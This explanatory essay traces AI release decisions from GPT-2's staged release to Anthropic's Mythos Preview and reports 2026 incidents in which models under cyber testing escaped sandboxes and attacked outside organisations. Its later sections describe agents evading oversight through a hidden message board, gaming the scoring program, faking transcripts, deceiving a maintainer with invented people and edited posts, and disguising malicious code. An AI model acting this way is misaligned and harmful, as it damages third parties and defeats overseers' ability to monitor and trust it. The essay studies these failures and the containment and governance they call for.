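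The Cornell team also asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of model out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 774-million version, released in August, had raised the score by 0.65 points, and doubling the model's size added only another 0.19. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI gave the small size of this last increase as a reason to publish, since the full version seemed little more dangerous than the one already public. That reasoning is sound for a single step, but if a developer repeats it at every stage, small increases can add up to a large one, because each model is compared only with its predecessor.

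OpenAI also built a program to recognise GPT-2's writing, and it detected about 95 per cent of the full model's text. OpenAI thought this too low for a detector working alone, and had estimated in August that a usable one would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time. The difference matters a great deal when most text is genuine. Suppose a website receives a million articles, of which 10,000 are synthetic, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At 95 per cent, it catches 9,500 synthetic articles but wrongly flags 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged articles are genuine. At 99.9 per cent, it wrongly flags only 990, and about nine in ten flagged articles are synthetic.

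Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, to see what a determined group could do with it. The models produced propaganda for each position. This demonstrated a dangerous capability, but it didn't show that any extremist group wanted the tool. In November, OpenAI reported that it had looked for actual misuse and found no strong evidence of it. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for either, and no cases. It conceded that it could not know of every threat.

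Meanwhile, other developers caught up. By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. None had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size, and Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had chosen to hold back their own larger models. Between August and November, others did publish larger models, so the last months of OpenAI's delay were more useful as practice than as protection. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give the field a complete test case.

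### Hype and closed science

Language researchers mostly disliked the decision. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that their two main complaints were that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract attention. In tweets that Packt collected, the AI researcher Mark Riedl said that withholding the model made it seem more impressive and prevented anyone from replicating it. Zachary Lipton, another researcher, considered the technology unremarkable, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language*.

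These complaints seem to conflict. If GPT-2 was ordinary, other researchers could build their own and lost little when OpenAI withheld it. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, reconciled the two in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. She argued that malicious people could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already published, while students and academics with few resources could not. On that view, the restriction mostly stopped legitimate researchers. This is her strongest point, but it assumes that the malicious people had money and skill. The restriction would also have kept out spammers who had neither.

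The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected to how OpenAI had withheld GPT-2. EFF noted that a few journalists had used the full model before publication, while academics had not, and that OpenAI had supported its fears with a list of general risks and no proper assessment. It also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means that a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and waits for a repair before publishing. GPT-2 did not fit that description because nobody could repair society's vulnerability to fake news, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model.

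OpenAI answered the complaint about dates by releasing the full model within the year. It never had a good answer to the complaint about repairs, because the detectors that might have provided one were not accurate enough. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, responded to the charge of hype by saying that the company was being cautious because it wasn't confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended this caution, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and social media had never been so widely trusted.

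By August opinions had softened a little. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Nvidia engineer Chip Huyen, who thought the staged release was useless for a model so easy to copy but possibly valuable as a precedent. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 as a recent graduate, argued that withholding it slowed defenders most, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a defence that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. He said developers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and OpenAI was making one because none existed.

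### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

The comparison with computer security fits Mythos Preview much better, because the weaknesses that worried Anthropic were in particular programs whose maintainers could repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most were zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic described some of the vulnerabilities in detail, and the model had found nearly all of these without human guidance.

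Anthropic gave three examples. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, went undetected for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary account could take complete control of a machine.

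That last example was closest to what alarmed the company. A flaw does no harm until somebody works out an exploit, a reliable way of using it, and a serious attack often needs several exploits in sequence. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Mythos Preview could both develop exploits and chain them together, and that this was among Anthropic's main reasons for avoiding a general release. This work had required rare skills, and Anthropic feared that anyone with the model would no longer need them.

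Anthropic announced no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It said it hoped to sell models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. Meanwhile, it gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it for defence. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100m in usage credits and donated $4m to open-source security groups.

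Simon Willison, an independent software developer, said the restriction "sounds necessary". Others were less comfortable with how Anthropic had reached it. Anthropic's if-then commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company wrote in the system card (the technical report published with the model) that the decision was not based on the policy's requirements. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter quotes this passage and suggests that either the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release, or it was meant for other dangers and Anthropic had sensibly gone beyond it.

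On either reading, Anthropic's existing commitments did not require the precaution it judged necessary. A law requiring the company to follow its own policy would still have let it sell Mythos Preview to everyone. The company's managers noticed a danger that the policy had missed, which supports leaving them room to act. But outsiders were also relying on managers who could have decided otherwise.

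Anthropic staff had been working with an early version of Mythos since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and many partners had used the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, another LessWrong post, argues that the partners' access already counted as public deployment, and that Anthropic was therefore late in publishing the risk discussion its policy required. Anthropic's announcement confirms the early access, but whether that counted as public deployment depends on a definition that Anthropic wrote and interprets.

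### Checking Anthropic's claims

Readers had reason to be suspicious in April 2026, much as they had in 2019. A company that says its product is too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. Outsiders could not try the model, and Anthropic could not prove its claim by publishing thousands of flaws, because criminals would have used them.

Anthropic dealt with part of this problem by publishing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Anyone with the document can repeat the calculation, but nobody can recover the document from the string, and changing a single word changes the string. For many of the flaws it could not yet describe openly, Anthropic published a hash of the details and promised to reveal the text once each flaw was fixed. Readers can then recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the text in April. Until then, they cannot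 tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

The repairs are better evidence, because maintainers have no reason to fix imaginary faults. Anthropic had reported all three of its examples to the software's maintainers, who had fixed them by the time of the announcement. But three examples cannot establish a claim about thousands. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, according to daily.dev's summary of the technical post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. If the model had found 5,000 flaws, outsiders could examine fewer than 50.

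The best independent evidence about attacks came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In one of its two kinds of test, capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, and no model could complete any of these before April 2025.

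UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview completed over 85 per cent of the tasks at one level of the easier exercises, about as many as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Sceptics could cite this result, but a test cannot show which model is best when several complete nearly all of its tasks.

AISI's other test was a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must attack. The range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16.

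Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI also made the attack easier than a real one by giving the model network access and leaving out defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the result is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

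AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt at the attack. Partners who have used up their credits pay $25 per million tokens they send and $125 per million the model writes, so an attempt using the whole allowance would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. With three successes in ten attempts, each completed attack would cost between about $8,000 and $42,000. An expert charging $200 an hour would do the same work for $4,000. On these figures, Mythos Preview would not save money for a criminal who already employed a good hacker. It would be more useful to the many who could pay for an attack but had nobody with the skill to carry it out.

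In May AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck. The result on "Cooling Tower" is harder to dismiss, because no earlier model had finished it. AISI confirmed that the model was dangerous, but not everything Anthropic had said about it, since neither range tests whether Mythos Preview can find thousands of unknown flaws in well-made software.

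### How much time the restriction bought

Anthropic warned in April that others would soon have these abilities, including some who might not be careful. Anthropic led the whole industry, but OpenAI was close behind by 13 May, 36 days after the announcement. By then, AISI had reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the trend it had forecast for cyber ability. The newer Mythos Preview still did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests.

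The protection from holding a model back would end if someone published the weights of an equally capable model. How soon that happens depends on how far behind the developers of open-weight models are and how fast they improve. A competitor's model does not by itself end the protection if that company also restricts access or filters dangerous requests.

AISI measures progress partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Suppose an open-weight model in April 2026 could complete tasks a quarter as long as Mythos Preview could, and so needed two doublings to catch up. Defenders would have until August 2027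 at the older rate, or January 2027 at the newer one. The Decoder adds that nobody yet knows whether the latest results are a new trend or a single jump. If they mark a faster trend, defenders have even less time.

A theft or leak could end the head start at once. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service, intending to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Anthropic's customers reach Mythos Preview through its own service or those of large cloud companies, so they can use the model without receiving a copy. This reduces the risk of a leak but does not protect against a thief who breaks into the computers that hold the weights.

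Whether a few months are enough depends on how fast people can repair software. Mythos Preview found flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, and a fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Finding more flaws does little good once maintainers have more reports than they can handle. Anthropic seems to have expected this, since it planned recommendations on sorting reports and automating repairs.

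By October 2026 Anthropic had gone from withholding one model to running a lasting system for deciding who could use the dangerous cyber abilities of many. On 6 October it widened access by opening an enlarged three-tier programme, through which qualified security professionals could apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer filters.

### Two kinds of danger, and two uses of delay

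OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 based on a forecast of harm. It knew the model could write convincing text, but it had to guess what fraudsters and propagandists might do with text that was so easy to produce. Anthropic had shown that Claude Mythos Preview could produce working attacks on named software. It still had to predict whether criminals would use the model and whether defenders would cope, but its prediction depended on far fewer guesses.

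The outside evidence also differed, though in both cases it came after the developer had decided to withhold the model. OpenAI's partners studied how people might misuse GPT-2, but none of the partners could say how much harm believable text would do. AISI tested the ability that concerned Anthropic, using a task with a clear end point, and compared several models. Both developers chose to allow the testing. If Anthropic had refused, AISI would have had no result to publish, and the public would have had only Anthropic's claims and a few patches as evidence.

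OpenAI used its delay for research, most of which clarified the problem without making anyone safer. Anthropic could use the dangerous ability itself for protection, because a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders. Few dangerous abilities can be used this way. A model that could design a pathogen would not supply a matching vaccine to everyone at risk, so a developer that withheld such a model could not count on using the delay to protect people as directly.

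The people left out also lost different things. In 2019 most academics lost the chance to study GPT-2, and some lost months of work on detection. In 2026 the excluded organisations lost a means of defence. A hospital that runs Linux benefits from a fix to Linux without access to Mythos Preview, but nobody uses the model to examine the hospital's own software. The first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and early access may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. Anthropic invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for access.

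Developers currently choose who gets early access to their models, but someone else could. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board make this choice in staged releases, partly to bring in a wider range of users and partly to protect auditors, who may soften their criticism if the developer can cut off their access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing.

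### Telling a successful precaution from a needless one

Critics of such precautions often object that nobody can prove they were unnecessary. If a developer withholds a model and no disaster follows, the developer can claim that the restriction worked, and a critic can reply that nothing would have happened anyway.

An example shows how far the objection holds. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would cause visible harm 90 per cent of the time if released and 10 per cent of the time if withheld. If the developer withholds the model and sees no harm, the chance that it was dangerous falls only to about 18 per cent. The lack of harm is almost no evidence of safety, because it was likely even if the model was dangerous. If the developer releases the model and sees no harm, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, so the lack of harm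 is good evidence that the model is safe.

The objection applies less strongly to GPT-2, because OpenAI eventually released the full model. thezvi calls the model harmless in hindsight but maintains that OpenAI's concern was reasonable when nobody knew what effect such text would have. The argument that the delay gave society nine months to prepare is hard to believe, because the main preparation was a detector that OpenAI itself thought inadequate, and other groups already had comparable models. The precaution was probably unnecessary, but it may still have been sensible given what OpenAI knew in February 2019.

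Anthropic's decision can be tested differently, because the company used the delay to get software flaws fixed. The flaw in OpenBSD was real whether or not any criminal would have found it, and its repair will protect users even if Mythos Preview never leaks. Researchers can measure how many flaws the partners fixed, how serious they were, and how many users had installed the repairs before a comparable model became widely available. They could also compare attacks on software that the partners had scanned with attacks on similar software that nobody had scanned. The comparison would be imperfect, since large companies defend themselves better anyway, but it would be stronger evidence than an absence of disasters.

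Only Anthropic and its partners have some of that information. In April the company promised to report publicly within 90 days what it had learned and the repairs it could disclose. No law set that deadline or specified what the report should contain, so Anthropic could decide which of these counts to include.

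## The 2026 break-ins by models under test

Withholding a model from release protects outsiders from customers who might misuse it, but not from what the model does during testing. In July 2026, AI agents running in a test inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face's servers. By 5 August, about two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI had disclosed that models under test had acted against other outsiders too.

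### How a hacking test reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company uses such results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

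OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

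Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without a direct internet connection, but could fetch software from a shared store inside OpenAI. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on these looked for other ways to score. Some found they could leave messages for one another in the store. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

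On 8 July agents exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. They collected login credentials that other people had left exposed and used some of them to get into Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they spread through parts of the company's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a first foothold to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

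The two reports disagree about the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they expected the program to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. The program made no such check, so an agent could have cheated successfully with the answer it already had, without the attack.

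### Two months of warnings

Agents had behaved this way before July. On 13 May an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to search for a missing file. On 26 May other agents got onto the internet through the store, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store, and the next day investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it.

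OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again within about a day. The incident response leads had not realised how much the agents were communicating. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these gaps in monitoring and governance, which seems right for early July. If OpenAI had waited to resume testing until somebody could explain what the agents had been doing, the intrusion would not have happened.

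Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an OpenAI alarm went off over a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Investigators following it up found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reported them to Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its breach. This was how OpenAI discovered, on 20 July, that it was the attacker, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks it out as the best detail of the story. OpenAI told the public a day later.

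OpenAI says its new system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight. Its staff had also received alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and testing continued after both.

### Three more testers

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests used environments from Irregular, an outside firm that builds such exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and they mistook real companies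 for part of the exercise.

Irregular was also the tester in Meta's case, which The Information first reported. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a source who said it had changed the victim's internal systems. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) dates Meta's statement to 5 August. Meta blamed an error by Irregular and did not name the victim. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement brief and vague. Because Irregular was involved in both companies' cases, a containment rule that bound only developers would leave out some of the people who set up the tests.

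AISI's agents already had internet access, which the institute had deliberately given them for a comparison of two cyber ranges. It had also switched off the developers' filters. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped every run within an hour and found no evidence of resulting harm.

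These runs began to go wrong on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. AISI is a public body with no product to sell, so commercial pressure cannot explain the mistake, and moving dangerous tests from companies to government would not by itself make them safe.

The table compares the delays for the three testers that gave dates for the events. OpenAI's delay starts at the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers. AISI's publication date comes from RANE's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026).

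| Tester | First action against outsiders | Tester understood | Public told | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic | April | 24 July | 30 July | At least 91 days |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | 10 days |

OpenAI's delay is 69 days if the count starts instead on 13 May, when its agent used the credential. Each tester went public within a week of understanding what had happened. Most of Anthropic's delay came before anyone knew that anything was wrong. A legal reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would not have shortened that period.

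### Why release is too late a checkpoint

A check before general release would have missed these events. OpenAI's research model would never have reached that check, since the company had no plan to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol could have passed and still taken part in the attack, because the customer version has safeguards that testers remove. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the systems around it could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Officials who examined only the customer version would have learned little about how the model behaved without that software and those instructions.

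A release gate can add to the danger. Officials cannot judge whether a model is safe to release unless somebody tests what it can do, so a stricter gate means more tests. In a hacking test, testers turn off a capable model's filters and tell it to attack a target. The test works best when the targets look real, but that also makes it harder for the model to recognise a real company. In one of Anthropic's tests, the made-up company shared its name with a real website, and Claude attacked that website.

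Testers may also see nothing wrong in a small trial and then cause an accident in the full evaluation, because a rare failure is more likely to occur over more runs. If a model breaks out of its test in one run in 10,000, the chance of at least one break-out is about 1 per cent in a trial of 100 runs, but about 86 per cent in an evaluation of 20,000 runs.

Testers need to turn off the filters that block dangerous actions, or they would measure the filters instead of the model. They can still monitor the test live, because a program that reads the agents' activity and alerts a person doesn't change the score unless that person steps in. Live monitoring was weak in every case where the tester described it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on coding by its staff, and AISI relied on general network security. Anthropic says real-time monitoring would have exposed the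 open connection sooner.

Given these events, someone outside the team running a dangerous test should confirm before it begins that the sandbox is sealed, the tasks can be done, and a person with the authority to stop everything is watching. This check would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It might not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents used flaws that nobody knew about, so the duty to stop matters more there.

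### Bad engineering or bad behaviour

Anthropic argues, with good reason, that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they found an internet connection that should not have been there. They got into the three organisations with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Checking the connection beforehand could have prevented all of it.

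The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package, and wrote in its reasoning that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The newest model, an internal research version, worked out that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but warns against reading much into three isolated cases with different tasks.

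AISI's results allow a better comparison, because all seven models had internet access. Agents went beyond the test in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, in one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in none of the 44 with the other five models. This difference suggests that internet access alone does not explain the behaviour. The comparison has flaws, since some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and weaker models may have lacked the skill to go beyond the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task within the rules, but AISI saw the same behaviour in other runs where the agent had the information it needed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a good name for carrying out a request in a way that nobody wanted.

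The evidence of a behavioural problem is strongest in OpenAI's case. During training, the research model earned rewards when it solved tasks by probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and it did this more often as one training run went on. OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

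Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the attack, took a milder view. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He was judging mainly from what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in to help the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious in its reasoning.

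Anthropic's break-ins were therefore mostly an engineering failure, while OpenAI's and AISI's also showed a fault in the models, which poor engineering allowed to affect systems outside the tests. A security standard for tests would be enough if the fault lay only in the test environment. But a model that has learned to get around obstacles may keep doing so when staff use it for ordinary work, where it often needs network access to be useful.

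### The rules in force that summer

No federal law in the United States set standards for containing a model under test. In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties, and said the country could not wait for a more serious incident to establish them. The federal arrangements that did exist covered a later stage than the developer's own tests. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) describes agreements under which the three companies would hand new models to the Commerce Department for security testing before deployment.

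The European Union's AI Act applied to general-purpose models by then, but it excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, unless the developer is deliberately trying it out in real-world conditions. OpenAI's research model probably fell within that exclusion. If a model is already on sale in Europe, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have been, the Act requires its developer to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. It is debatable whether the theft of code and credentials counts as a serious incident, because the Act's definition focuses on harms such as death, damage to health and disruption of critical infrastructure.

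California's disclosure law covers the risks of using a model inside the company, but most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or catastrophe. Britain had no statute on frontier models, and AISI tested them by arrangement with their developers.

General law also applied. Computer-crime statutes usually require intent to gain unauthorised access, and nobody at these companies seems to have intended it. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence. Anthropic's victims could not have considered a claim until Anthropic told them about the break-ins, because the two it had contacted by 30 July had noticed nothing. Shavell described this weakness in liability, where an injurer escapes because the victim does not know whom to blame.

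A rule made before any harm occurred could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion if it had covered testing and required developers to stop whenever agents took control of systems outside their sandbox. OpenAI would then have had to stop on 5 July, six days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Lawmakers could have written such a rule without foreseeing message boards or swarms of agents. But the rule would have depended on OpenAI's staff recognising and reporting the takeover, or on an inspector with access to the logs.

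### What insiders caught and what outsiders found

OpenAI's monitoring found agents misbehaving inside its own network on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but it did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect the attack to the misbehaviour. Anthropic's review was thorough, but Anthropic started it only because of OpenAI's disclosure, which followed from Hugging Face's discovery. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the break-ins that began in April might still be unknown. AISI did better and noticed its problem within three days, but the malicious code failed because a maintainer refused it, and AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases.

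The outside investigation found that agents had faked results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and it gave a different account of their motives. The experiments were small, and wherever agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, the aim was to fool the scoring program, not people. Agents were less honest elsewhere. One used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The investigation warned that auditors who rely on an agent's records have to consider whether the agent could have altered them.

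OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. The researchers had six days on its premises and could not run the research model, and OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. However, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data, which improved their findings, and METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but admit that, while drafting, they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

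Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the review focused on a narrow period, 7 to 13 July. Officially it went back to 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the May training runs or OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. That account is believable because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether it is complete.

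A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent inquiry on such terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested making such inquiries compulsory after serious incidents. METR has asked for similar but voluntary inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take months. When Anthropic and AISI published their reports, each was discussing an outside review with METR, but no law required either to go through with it.

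## Promises to pause and the pauses of 2026

When a test reveals a problem with a model, the developer has to decide for itself whether to stop, under pressure from customers, investors and competitors. Several AI companies tried to settle part of that decision in advance by publishing what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind and withdrew the central part of it in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped work several times anyway.

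### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. For each level, Anthropic listed the abilities that would put a model there and the precautions the company would need before training or selling such a model. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said the levels would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too capable for the precautions it had in place.

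The promise depended on regular testing. Anthropic committed to testing a model in training each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. A model with 100 times the effective compute of its predecessor would therefore be tested at 4, 16 and 64 times its predecessor's level. If a test revealed an ability from the next level, Anthropic had to have that level's precautions ready or stop until it did.

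People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on a promise to pause if a model demonstrates a dangerous ability. Those who think the danger is remote expect the promise never to take effect, while those who think it is close get a pause when one is needed. Because the trigger is a demonstrated ability, the company does not have to wait for someone to be harmed or rely on a forecast.

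In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. The precautions were ready, so it did not have to pause. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the third level was right for that model but argues that Anthropic's process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. An if-then commitment can fail this way without being openly broken, because the company never has to do what it promised if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

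### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes its plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and its assessments of the danger from its models in Risk Reports.

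Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said it could not know in advance where to set every danger threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, maintained that the new version preserved the original goals.

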